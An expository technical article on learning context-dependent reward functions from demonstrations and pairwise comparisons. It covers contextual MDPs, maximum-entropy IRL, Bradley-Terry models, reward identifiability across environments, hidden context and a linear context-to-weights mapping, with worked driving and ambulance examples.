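# Learning reward functions that depend on context and carry over to new contexts

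## What a context-dependent reward is and how rewards are learned

A reward function assigns a number to each state an agent can reach, and the agent tries to maximise its total reward. Engineers write some reward functions by hand. Others are learned from people, who demonstrate the behaviour they want or say which of two behaviours is better. An algorithm then infers rewards that would explain those demonstrations or judgements. A context-dependent reward function takes as input both the state and the circumstances that change what people want. For example, driving on the left should earn a high reward in Britain and a low one in France.

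Gao, Hsu and Lee (2022), in *Context-Hierarchy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a small test problem. A simulated vehicle on a 32-by-32 grid has to cross an intersection of two eight-lane roads. The context consists of the traffic rule (keep right or keep left) and the driver's intention (go straight, turn left or turn right), which gives six contexts. The researchers wrote the true reward themselves, so they could check what the algorithms learned. It is 0 in a correct lane, −10 in a wrong one, −5 for mounting the centre divider and +1 for getting through the intersection. The correct lanes switch with the traffic rule, but the penalty for mounting the divider is the same in all six contexts.

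Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes (MDPs). An MDP consists of states, actions, dynamics (the probability of each next state after each action), a reward function and usually a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. A feature is a measured property of a state, such as whether the vehicle is on the divider. A common form for the reward is a weighted sum of features (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

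The version with contexts goes back to Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor (2015), in *Contextual Markov Decision Processes*. They define a contextual MDP as a set of contexts together with a function that maps each context to an MDP. All of these MDPs share the same states and actions, while the rewards, the dynamics and the starting states may differ. With a weighted sum of features, the reward becomes

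$$R(s,c) = w(c)^\top \phi(s),$$

where $s$ is the state, $c$ the context, $\phi(s)$ the list of features and $w(c)$ the weights that apply in that context. Take three features for the junction: being in a right-hand lane, being in a left-hand lane, being on the divider. Under keep right the weights are (0, −10, −5), and under keep left they are (−10, 0, −5). The bonus for getting through needs a further feature. In general $R(s,c)$ can be any function of the two inputs, for instance a neural network.

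When the context stays fixed for a whole episode, Hallak and colleagues think it is a mistake to include it in the state and use an ordinary MDP instead. No action takes a car from a state where traffic keeps right to one where it keeps left, so the larger MDP splits into unconnected parts and generalises less well. Their algorithms dealt with contexts that change only the dynamics. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs* (Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues, 2019) posed the reward problem, in which the learner observes demonstrations from an optimal policy in contexts drawn from some distribution and has to recover the mapping from context to reward.

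### Demonstrations and comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward from demonstrations. Many rewards fit any set of demonstrations, including one that is zero everywhere, so a method needs some principle for choosing. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, chose the distribution over paths that matches the demonstrated features and is otherwise as noncommittal as possible. When actions have certain outcomes, it gives a path $\zeta$ the probability

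$$P(\zeta \mid \theta) = \frac{e^{\theta^\top f_\zeta}}{Z(\theta)},$$

where $f_\zeta$ is the sum of the features along the path, $\theta$ the reward weights and $Z$ the total over all paths, which makes the probabilities sum to one. Three routes with equal reward therefore get a third each. A rival model that chooses action by action can give them 50%, 25% and 25%, merely because two of the routes share their first stretch of road.

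Learning consists of raising the probability of the demonstrations. The gradient is simple: the average feature counts in the demonstrations minus the counts the current reward would produce. Suppose there are only two routes through the junction and one feature, equal to 1 if the route uses a wrong lane and 0 otherwise. One demonstration in ten uses a wrong lane, so the demonstrated average is 0.1. At $\theta = 0$ both routes have probability 0.5, the gradient is 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, and the weight falls. It comes to rest at about −2.2, where the model also puts probability 0.1 on the wrong lane. (If all ten demonstrations kept to the correct lane, the weight would go on falling for ever. Gao and colleagues add a penalty on large parameters, which stops it.)

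The same idea works on state visits when a neural network replaces the weights. Training lowers the reward of states that the current policy visits more often than the expert did and raises the reward of states it visits less often. Each update requires solving the MDP for the current reward, which requires a model of the dynamics. The 2008 formula is an approximation when the dynamics are random. A later variant, maximum causal entropy IRL, handles the randomness properly. Gleave and Toyer (2022) described it in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* as the most popular formulation of IRL at that time.

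Preference comparisons ask less of people, who need only recognise good behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed contractors pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. With the context written in, it reads

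$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A,c) - R(B,c))}},$$

where $R(A,c)$ is the total reward of clip A in context $c$. Say that in clip A the vehicle gets through the junction cleanly, for a total of +1, and in clip B it gets through but mounts the divider once, for a total of −4. The difference is 5, so the model predicts that a person prefers A with probability 0.993. Training adjusts the reward to make the recorded choices probable. If the person picks A, the loss (the negative logarithm of the predicted probability) is 0.007, and if the person picks B it is 5.0. Christiano and colleagues found it helpful to assume that people answer at random a tenth of the time. This pulls the prediction down to 0.94 and keeps a single slip of attention from costing so much.

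With only two possible paths, the maximum-entropy formula is the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, the maximum-entropy formula compares a demonstration with every path the driver could have taken, while the Bradley-Terry model compares a clip only with the other clip. Fitting a reward to comparisons therefore requires no model of the dynamics. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to whole driving trajectories, with annotators judging which of two was more ethically appropriate. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the standard reward model for language models is also based on the Bradley-Terry model, with written answers in place of clips.

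### Why neither separate rewards nor one pooled reward will do

If the contexts are few and known, the obvious design is to learn a separate reward for each. Hallak and colleagues call separate models the default when nothing more is known about how the contexts relate. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses this design with users rather than traffic rules as the contexts, fitting a separate Bradley-Terry reward to each user's comparisons.

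Learning a separate reward for each context takes more data. Sixty demonstrations spread evenly over the six driving contexts leave ten for each, and the learner has to discover six times that the divider is bad. Distinguishing wet roads from dry ones makes twelve contexts with five demonstrations each. Gao and colleagues tested a method that learns its rewards almost independently, on a task in which a simulated taxi fetches and delivers passengers across ten contexts. It converged more slowly than their own method, which shares parts of the reward between contexts. More data would presumably narrow the gap, but a separate-rewards design has no reward for a new context, however much data it has from the known ones.

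The opposite design pools the data from all contexts and learns a single $R(s)$, which can work when preferences stay the same across contexts. Ziebart and colleagues learned one set of weights from 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers and more than 100,000 miles of driving, assuming that a driver's road preferences do not depend on the destination. Their model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72% for a model that picked the fastest route.

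Suppose instead that half the driving demonstrations come from keep-right countries and half from keep-left ones, and the data do not record which. The feature "in a right-hand lane" then averages 0.5, which is what a weight of zero produces, so the learner gives lanes no weight. Learning from pairwise comparisons has a similar problem. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training finds the scores whose predicted preference probabilities are as close as possible to those in the data, as measured by KL divergence, a standard distance between probability distributions. If the data omit the traffic rule, those probabilities mix the preferences of both groups. An even split therefore gives the two lanes equal scores, while a 70 to 30 split in favour of keep-right gives the right-hand lane an advantage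 of about 0.85, although the true difference for a single step is 10. The fitted reward looks like a mild preference that everybody holds, when the data actually combine strong, opposite preferences, and a policy that maximises it will keep right everywhere.

In *Contextual Intelligence*, Biedenkapp gives a minimal example of the problem for policies. The action and the context are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 when they differ. An agent that cannot observe the context cannot tell which action is better.

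Supplying the context as an extra input removes this obstacle, but perhaps not every difficulty. In the junction task, Gao and colleagues gave every method the context labels, including one that used a single undivided neural network. That network learned to tell left-side from right-side driving but still confused going straight with turning. This result comes from one network on one task, so it does not show that such networks fail in general.

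### How the context reaches the learner

In the junction data, each step of a demonstration consists of a context label, a state and an action. Gao and colleagues split a demonstration wherever the label changes. The labels matter because the vehicle observes only its rough position and the road surface in the cells around it, and it can't infer the traffic rule from either.

In other problems, the context is part of the observed state but isn't labeled. *Designing Context-Sensitive Norm Inverse Reinforcement Learning Framework for Norm-Compliant Autonomous Agents* gives the example of a domestic robot whose privacy norm applies when it enters a bathroom where a person may be present, but not when it enters the kitchen. The robot's sensors may well register the room along with the light level, the floor covering and many other features, and the learner has to work out that the privacy norm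 depends on the room.

The context can also be hidden, absent from both the labels and the state. In *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the state includes the positions, orientations and velocities of the vehicles, but not the driver's intention, which governs the actions. Hallak and colleagues give the example of a website that has to infer a visitor's age or gender from the pages the visitor opens. When the context is hidden, a learner can only represent it by a variable inferred from behaviour.

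The same country could fall under any of the three headings, depending on the data. The data file might have a column for it, the camera images might show its road signs, or the data might contain only anonymous tracks.

### Contexts absent from training

A system that has learned what people want in one setting will be used in others, so the subject matters for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people actually want. According to a well-known argument, which Arora and Doshi credit to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a small change in the dynamics can make a learned policy useless while the reward still applies. On an icy road, for example, a driver still wants to stay in lane and off the divider. But the argument assumes that the change leaves the goal the same. A car trained in France and taken to Britain with its reward intact will drive skillfully on the wrong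 side of the road. Biedenkapp gives the example of a self-driving car that leaves the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, and must obey a limit as soon as it crosses the border.

The difficulty of a new context depends on how it relates to the old ones. It may lie between them, as when the demonstrations cover speed limits of 30 and 50 and the car meets a limit of 40. A natural assumption in this case is that the reward changes smoothly with the context. Modi, Jiang and colleagues make a similar assumption in *Markov Decision Processes with Continuous Side Information*, for contexts such as a patient's baseline measurements before treatment. Chapman, Karhadkar and Montúfar (2025) show in *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* that, given smoothness, if the learner also knows how rewards and dynamics change around one training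 context, the error in its estimate of long-run reward grows at most with the square of the distance from that context. They add that generalising from a few contexts to new ones is impossible without enough structure or prior information.

Smoothness does not help with a new combination of known values. Suppose a learner is trained on five of the six driving contexts, and the left turn under keep left is held out. The training data include both keep left and left turns, but the held-out context does not lie between two others on any scale. The learner has to assume something about how the parts combine, for example that the lane penalty depends on the rule alone. Such assumptions can be wrong because the rule and the intention interact, as when a left turn crosses the oncoming traffic under keep right but not under keep left.

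A new context can also include a value that appears in none of the six contexts, such as a driver who wants to make a U-turn. The six contexts don't determine the reward for that driver, so the missing information has to come from somewhere else, such as a written description or a few demonstrations. Using the reward with no data from the new context is called zero-shot transfer, and using it with a few examples from that context is called few-shot transfer.

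### Measuring a learned reward

Researchers evaluate learned rewards with indirect measures because comparing the learned values with the true ones is of limited use. Arora and Doshi explain that multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the best policy, and that two rewards that agree almost everywhere can produce quite different behaviour.

Held-out likelihood is the probability that the learned reward assigns to demonstrations kept out of training, computed with a formula such as Ziebart's. It doesn't require knowing the true reward, so it can be used on recordings of real people.

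Expected value difference is the total true reward that the best policy would collect, minus what a policy optimised for the learned reward collects:

$$\mathrm{EVD} = V^{\pi^*}_{R^*} - V^{\pi_R}_{R^*}.$$

Suppose the best policy earns +1 at the junction, and the learned policy also gets through but spends one step in a wrong lane and earns −9. Ignoring discounting, the difference is 10. A difference of zero means the learned policy does as well as the best one. Computing the difference requires the true reward, so in practice the measure is limited to simulations.

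Ranking accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the learned reward gives the higher score to the option the person preferred. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking ranking accuracy, calibration (whether predictions made with 70% confidence come true 70% of the time), and the resulting behaviour, because the raw score has no absolute meaning.

Return after training is the total true reward, or some stand-in for it, that an agent collects once it has trained on the learned reward. It comes nearest to what users care about, but it depends on both the quality of the learned reward and how easy it is to learn from. Christiano and colleagues found that on some tasks agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the true reward. They suggested that the human feedback may have given the agents more guidance along the way.

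## What data from several contexts reveal and what they leave open

Some changes to a reward function leave the optimal policy unchanged in the environment where the demonstrations took place but change it in others. A learner that infers one of these altered rewards will appear correct until the dynamics change.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

The best-known changes of this kind are potential-based shaping, which Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace to a 1999 paper by Andrew Ng and co-authors. Pick any number $\Phi(s)$ for each state, its potential, and add $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step from $s$ to $s'$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole episode the additions come to

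$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because every potential after the first appears once with a plus and once with a minus. All policies lose the same amount, so their ranking stays as it was.

The trouble starts when the reward depends only on the state and the action, as it usually does in IRL. The addition then has to use the average potential of the next state:

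$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The dynamics $P$ are now part of the reward. If they change, the terms no longer cancel.

In an example with three states, a driver at a fork in the road can turn left to a charging station or right to a car park, and the trip ends at either one. The driver values the station at 1 and everything else at 0. The station has a potential of 3, the other two states have a potential of 0, and there is no discounting.

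| | Turning left | Turning right | At the station | At the car park |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped reward | 3 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Turning left earns 1 under both rewards and turning right earns 0, so no demonstration at this fork can distinguish the two rewards. Then roadworks swap the two exits. The true reward now favours turning right, which earns 1. The shaped reward gives 3 for turning left and −2 for turning right, so a policy trained on it turns left and ends up in the car park. The learner has mistaken a means of reaching the station for something the driver values in itself.

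Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour summarise earlier proofs that shaping is the only ambiguity left if the learner knows the expert's policy exactly and the expert chooses somewhat at random, favouring better actions, as in maximum-entropy IRL. Shaping still leaves one free number per state. An expert who always takes the best action reveals less. For example, a driver who turns left every time would do so whether the station was worth 1 or 100.

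### What a second environment adds

Now let the learner also watch the driver after the roadworks. Before them, a driver of the maximum-entropy kind turns left with probability 0.73, which corresponds to an advantage of 1. Afterwards the probability is 0.27, an advantage of −1. Write $\ell$ and $\rho$ for the rewards of turning left and right, and $x$ and $y$ for those of the station and the car park. Then

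$$\ell + x - \rho - y = 1, \qquad \ell + y - \rho - x = -1.$$

Adding the equations gives $\ell = \rho$, and subtracting them gives $x - y = 1$, so the driver doesn't care which way to turn and prefers the station by exactly 1. The shaped reward fails the second equation, where it gives 5. The data leave open only a constant added to both turns or to both destinations, and neither constant affects a choice at this fork.

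Earlier work had turned this idea into a general test for two environments with dynamics $P^0$ and $P^1$ and a shared reward:

$$\operatorname{rank}\left[\,E - \gamma P^0,\; E - \gamma P^1\,\right] = 2|\mathcal{S}| - 1.$$

Here $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of states and $E$ copies each state's potential to every action available in that state, so the columns of $E - \gamma P$ span all the shaping changes possible under $P$. If the test succeeds, only constant changes count as shaping in both environments.

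But the test requires the experts' exact policies, which a finite number of demonstrations can only approximate. Suppose the roadworks redirect only one car in a hundred. The two equations still differ, so in principle they have a single solution. But subtracting them now leaves $0.02\,(x - y) = 0.02$, so an error of up to 0.02 in the measured advantage can put the estimated value of the station anywhere between 0 and 2.

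Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give a harsher example with two states and two actions, where the expert wants to be in state 1. The actions have no effect in one environment and a very slight effect in the other. The rank test succeeds, but both experts also look almost optimal under the exact negative of the true reward, which penalises state 1. In a third environment, where actions do matter, a policy trained on this negated reward tends to leave state 1.

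They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle $\theta$ between the two sets of shaping changes (the second principal angle; the first is always zero because both sets contain the constants). If both experts are within $\hat\varepsilon$ of optimal under the learned reward, the loss in any new environment is at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma \sin^2(\theta/2)},$$

where $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants of the problem. For small angles, halving the angle quadruples the bound. A companion result covers a single expert, whose reward transfers approximately to environments with similar dynamics. The bounds are loose, as the paper acknowledges, and with ordinary entropy the constant can grow exponentially with the planning horizon. The direction of the effect did hold in a gridworld, where one expert faced a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger winds made the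 two environments more different, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid with its actions relabelled.

If we assume that the reward depends only on the state, then $\ell = \rho$ in the fork example, and one environment is enough. But this assumption would be wrong for a driver who dislikes turning across traffic, and demonstrations at the original fork could not reveal the error.

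All these results also require the reward to stay the same across environments. Wet and dry roads in one country can serve as the two environments if drivers want the same things on both, but French and British roads can't, because the lane penalty, which is part of the reward, differs between the two countries.

### Choosing where to watch

Some environments reveal much more than others, so a learner that can choose between them should need fewer demonstrations. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) illustrates this with a maze that has three goal squares and patches of lava. The expert always walks to the nearest goal, so even a thousand demonstrations in one maze would not reveal the other two. Demonstrations in three well-chosen mazes revealed all the goals and most of the lava.

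Their method keeps a probability distribution over possible rewards. For each candidate environment it finds the policy with the smallest expected loss under that distribution, and it then asks for a demonstration where even this policy does worst:

$$\max_{T}\, \min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{R}\left[V^{*}_{R,T} - V^{\pi}_{R,T}\right].$$

Here $T$ is the environment's dynamics and $V$ is the expected total reward. If the quantity reaches zero, the average of the remaining candidate rewards yields an optimal policy in every environment on the list. This condition is weaker than recovering the true reward but arguably more useful, since it does not require learning the reward of squares that no good policy would visit.

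In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) select environments by how much information they would add about the reward, and they prove a bound on the resulting loss. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other part comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, so more data cannot reduce it.

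They tested the methods on small random problems with 20 states, measuring the worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments after 100 demonstrations. When some training environments were nearly redundant, their selection rule had a loss of 0.126 (0.136 for the version that the proof covers), compared with 0.165 for the rule of Kleine Buening and colleagues and 0.196 for taking the environments in turn. IRL from a single environment had a loss of 0.244, worse than the 0.200 from copying the expert's actions, contrary to the common claim that rewards transfer better than policies. When the training environments all differed from one another about equally, careful selection was only slightly better than taking them in turn (0.029 against 0.032).

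The two rules also select different environments for demonstrations. Villin and colleagues found that their rule often picked mazes with every goal walled off. In such a maze, a somewhat random expert wanders evenly over the squares within reach, which shows that those squares are equally good. The loss-based rule would not pick this maze, because no policy does much worse there than any other.

Comparisons between trajectories can also leave the reward undetermined. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study rewards that are weighted sums of features. They consider all the ways feature totals can differ between possible trajectories in an environment. If a second environment allows differences that no combination of the first environment's differences can produce, some wrong reward fits all possible feedback from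 the first environment but fails in the second. For example, if every route through the training junctions crosses the divider exactly once, the divider's weight cancels out of every comparison, so +5 fits as well as −5.

Within one environment, unlimited comparisons narrow down the possible rewards further than unlimited demonstrations do, because a person can also rank two bad routes, or two routes with different starting points. With only five queries, demonstrations do better in the paper's example, since a single demonstration implies that the chosen route beats all the alternatives. The paper's teaching algorithm first picks environments that together reveal every available distinction between rewards, and then picks the feedback. On ten held-out layouts it reached zero or near-zero loss, while random feedback with the same budget did not. But the teacher in these experiments uses the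 true reward to make its choices, so the result is best read as a measure of how much good selection could achieve.

### When nobody records the context

Everything so far assumes that the learner knows which environment each demonstration came from. Without that knowledge, the variety of environments that narrowed the set of possible rewards can mislead the learner. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) gives a counterexample with two contexts and one shared reward, where the expert can see the context but the learner can't.

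From a starting state $s_0$, the expert can go left to $s_1$, which it prefers, or right to $s_2$. In context 0 the choice doesn't affect the rest of the trip, so the expert goes left. In context 1 the left branch leads back to the start and only the right branch leads to a desirable state $s_3$, so the expert goes right. This is like choosing between a scenic road and a dull one when a bridge on the scenic road is sometimes closed.

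Let $\eta$ be the share of demonstrations that pass through $s_1$. The crudest form of IRL averages over the contexts and makes reward proportional to how often the expert visits a state, with some positive constant $c$:

$$r(s_1) = c\,\eta, \qquad r(s_2) = c\,(1-\eta), \qquad r(s_3) = c.$$

If the bridge is closed on 70% of trips, $\eta$ is 0.3, and the learner assigns a reward of $0.3c$ to the scenic road and $0.7c$ to the dull road. It ranks the two roads in the wrong order whenever $\eta$ is below one half, and more data only increases its confidence in that ranking.

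When the context is known, the same demonstrations lead to the right answer. In context 0 the expert takes the scenic road, so the difference $r(s_1) - r(s_2)$ must be positive. In context 1 the expert gives up that difference to reach $s_3$ instead of returning to $s_0$, so the later gain must be larger:

$$\gamma\left[r(s_3) - r(s_0)\right] > r(s_1) - r(s_2) > 0.$$

The state $s_3$ is therefore worth more than $s_0$, and the demonstrations with the bridge closed provide evidence about the destination.

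Real IRL methods are less crude than counting visits, so Vuorio and colleagues also ran an experiment on a similar problem, in which the expert's preferred route was closed in 90% of cases. Maximum-entropy IRL without the context learned a reward that produced a worse policy, while a version that accounted for the context matched training on the true reward. But that version used the exact probability of each context given the demonstration, so the experiment shows the value of knowing the context, not how well a learner could infer it.

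It is also not always apparent from a data set that a variable is missing. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors give treatment A to the quarter of patients who have low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the records omit blood pressure, ordinary IRL may infer a reward under which B is better and a quarter of the decisions were mistakes. The records are just as consistent with every doctor having been right. Choosing between these explanations depends on whether one trusts the records to be complete or the doctors to be right. A hidden variable can always be made to fit the records, because one that is free enough to encode each doctor's whole sequence of actions explains all of them perfectly.

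### What pooled comparisons rank

For comparisons there is an exact account of what pooling does. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, take hidden context broadly, to include the annotator's identity, the day of the week and the instructions the annotator received. Let $p(a,b)$ be the share of all judgements, across hidden contexts, that favour $a$ over $b$. The Borda count, named after a voting rule, is the average of these shares over the set $\mathcal{A}$ of options:

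$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward ranks the options in exactly this order if the data are unlimited, the pairs are chosen at random, and the model can give each option any score.

The option that wins most comparisons can be worse on average. Suppose A is better by 1 in 60% of cases and B is better by 10 in the other 40%. On average, B is better by $0.4 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 3.4$. If people always pick what is better for them, A still wins 60% of the comparisons and gets the higher learned reward, because each comparison counts the same no matter how much better the chosen option is.

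Noise in people's choices can help here, but not reliably. If people choose with Bradley-Terry probabilities within each context, those who slightly prefer A pick it only 73% of the time, and those who strongly prefer B almost never pick A. A's share of the comparisons falls to 44%, so B ranks first, which is correct because B is better on average. But if A's advantage among those who prefer it rises from 1 to 3, A wins 57% of the comparisons even though B is still better by 2.2 on average.

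The ranking also depends on which other options are included. Suppose 60% of people rank A over B over C and 40% rank B over C over A. A wins if only A and B are compared. When C is added, A beats each rival 60% of the time, while B beats A 40% of the time and C every time. B then has the higher Borda count, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A company could reverse a learned preference just by adding a third kind of answer to the comparison set.

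Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Pooled feedback trains the chatbot to mention the grant less, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms those who need it. Asking people for numerical scores and fitting them by least squares would instead rank responses by their average benefit. But if the chatbot could learn who needs the grant, it would not have to use either ranking for everyone, since the right answer differs between the two groups.

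### When context and feature always vary together

Even when the context is recorded, a learner may be unable to tell how it affects the reward. Suppose all the keep-left demonstrations come from rainy days and all the keep-right ones from dry days. Let $c$ be 1 under keep left and $f$ be 1 on a wet road, with both 0 otherwise, and let the reward for being in the right-hand lane be $\alpha c + \beta f$. In the training data $c$ and $f$ are always equal, so the data determine only the sum $\alpha + \beta$, say −10.

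Each recorded trajectory then gets the same reward under the weights (−10, 0), (0, −10) and (−5, −5). Each demonstration and comparison therefore has the same probability under all three, so no method can choose between them from these data alone. On a dry day in Britain, however, they penalise the right-hand lane by 10, 0 and 5 respectively. A learner that penalises large squared weights will settle on (−5, −5), but because of the penalty on weights rather than the data. Testing on held-out data from the same rainy and dry days won't reveal a mistake either.

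A few demonstrations from dry British roads, or comparisons of simulated clips in which the weather and the traffic rule vary separately, would show whether the lane penalty depends on the rule or on the rain. If the training data contain only a handful of such exceptions, the weights are identifiable but poorly estimated, as the value of the station was when the roadworks redirected one car in a hundred. Without any exceptions, the designer has to specify that the penalty depends on the rule and not on the rain. If that assumption is right, the learner will get dry British roads right, but the training data can't test the assumption because they would fit equally well if it were wrong.

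## Learning a mapping from observed context to reward weights

The simplest assumption a designer can make about how contexts relate is that the reward weights are a linear function of the context. Belogolovsky and colleagues describe the context by a vector $c$ of $d$ known numbers and the state by $k$ features, and write the reward as

$$R(s,c) = c^\top W \phi(s).$$

The learner has to find the matrix $W$, which has a row for each number in the context $c$ and a column for each feature. In the analysis, the numbers in $c$ are never negative and add up to one. Every context is then a weighted average of $d$ basic contexts, and each row of $W$ holds the reward weights for one of them.

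Take an ambulance service that grades its trips by urgency. A full emergency has the context (1, 0) and a routine transfer has (0, 1). There are two features: the minutes a route saves and the number of stretches it runs off the road. The drivers' true weights are (1, −1) in an emergency and (1, −5) on a routine transfer. For a trip halfway between the two, the linear form gives

$$(0.5,\ 0.5)\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & -5 \end{pmatrix} = (1,\ -3).$$

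On a trip halfway in urgency between an emergency and a routine transfer, a shortcut with one off-road stretch is worth taking if it saves more than three minutes, compared with one minute in an emergency and five on a routine transfer. The learner infers the three-minute threshold without observing any trips of that urgency. It learns four numbers regardless of how many grades of urgency there are, whereas learning a separate reward for each of ten grades would require twenty.

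The linear form also limits which new contexts the learner can handle. The weights for a blend always lie between those of the basic contexts. If a third kind of trip never occurs in training, the demonstrations provide no information about its row of $W$.

### The loss and one step of learning

Let $\mu_c^\pi$ be the discounted feature totals that a policy $\pi$ collects on average in context $c$, and $\mu_c^*$ the expert's totals. Under a guess $W$, the policy's total reward is $c^\top W \mu_c^\pi$. The loss is

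$$\mathrm{Loss}(W) = \mathbb{E}_c\left[\max_\pi\; c^\top W\left(\mu_c^\pi - \mu_c^*\right)\right],$$

which is the amount by which the best policy beats the expert under the guessed reward, averaged over contexts. It can't be negative, because the expert's own policy is one of the candidates. If it is zero, the expert is optimal under the guessed reward in every context that can occur. A matrix of zeros also has zero loss, and the algorithm avoids this solution by rescaling $W$ to length one after each step.

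For any fixed policy, the expression inside the maximum is linear in $W$. A maximum of linear functions is convex, so the loss has no local minimum that is worse than the global one. But it has kinks where the best policy switches, and an ordinary gradient does not exist there. A subgradient serves instead: it is the slope of a plane that touches the loss at the current $W$ and never rises above it. To compute one, the learner finds the best policy $\hat\pi$ for the current guess, holds it fixed and differentiates:

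$$g = c\left(\mu_c^{\hat\pi} - \mu_c^*\right)^\top.$$

Learning depends on the difference between two sets of feature totals, as in maximum-entropy IRL, but here one set comes from the single best policy. The context determines how much of the correction each row receives.

Suppose the learner starts with weights of (1, −1) in both rows. It then observes a driver on a routine transfer who stays on the main road, although a shortcut with one off-road stretch would have saved three minutes.

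1. The context (0, 1) selects the second row, so the current weights are (1, −1).
2. Under these weights the shortcut scores 3 − 1 = 2 and the main road scores 0. The best policy takes the shortcut, and the loss is 2.
3. The feature totals are (3, 1) for the shortcut and (0, 0) for the driver, a difference of (3, 1).
4. Multiplying by the context gives a subgradient of (0, 0) for the first row and (3, 1) for the second.
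5. With a step size of 0.1, the second row becomes (1 − 0.3, −1 − 0.1) = (0.7, −1.1).

The shortcut now scores 1. A second step on the same demonstration brings the row to (0.4, −1.2), where both routes score 0 and the loss disappears. (Rescaling the whole matrix by a positive number would not change any decision.) Under the learned weights, avoiding an off-road stretch is worth three minutes, although the true value is five. The driver's refusal of a shortcut that saves three minutes only shows that the value is at least three. Raising the estimate would require a demonstration in which the driver refuses a shortcut that saves four.

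For a halfway trip, with context (0.5, 0.5), the same feature difference would have moved both rows, each by half as much. This is how demonstrations in one context inform the reward in others. The method also doesn't need the expert's exact feature totals, because one demonstration from a randomly chosen context gives a noisy estimate of the subgradient that is right on average, apart from a small error if the demonstration is cut short.

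### Choosing an algorithm

Belogolovsky and colleagues compare four ways to find $W$. The table gives the number of demonstrations each needs to reach an error of $\varepsilon$, leaving out constants and minor factors.

| Algorithm | Dependence on the error | Dependence on the size of $W$ | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projected subgradient descent | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $dk$ | Planning at every step |
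| Exponential weights | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $\log dk$ | No negative weights |
| Evolution strategies | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | Looser bound than descent | Hundreds of loss evaluations per step |
| Ellipsoid, exact feature totals | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ | $d^2k^2$ | Expert must judge every policy |
| Ellipsoid, sampled trajectories | $1/\varepsilon^2$ | $d^2k^4$ | Expert must judge individual actions |

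The ambulance example uses projected subgradient descent. Exponential weights multiplies each entry of $W$ by a factor instead of adding to it, and requires the entries to be positive and sum to one. This rules out negative weights, but a designer can still penalize a behavior by rewarding its absence, for example with a feature that is positive while the car is on the road. Evolution strategies tries random changes to $W$ and measures the loss, so it doesn't need subgradients.

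The ellipsoid method keeps a region that contains every matrix not yet ruled out, and acts on the matrix at its centre. When the resulting policy falls short, the expert provides a demonstration, which rules out half the region. The algorithm then draws the smallest ellipsoid around the remaining half. This new ellipsoid includes much of the space just ruled out, so the region shrinks slowly. With nine weights, each demonstration is guaranteed to reduce the volume by about 5%.

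*Contextual Inverse Optimization* (Besbes, Fonseca and Lobel, 2021) uses ellipsoids on a related problem. In each round, a decision-maker observes the context, picks an action and then learns which action an expert would have picked, but never learns the cost of its own action. The unknown cost vector is the same in every round, and the context enters through a known function. The linear mapping has the same form once the entries of $W$ are stacked into one vector.

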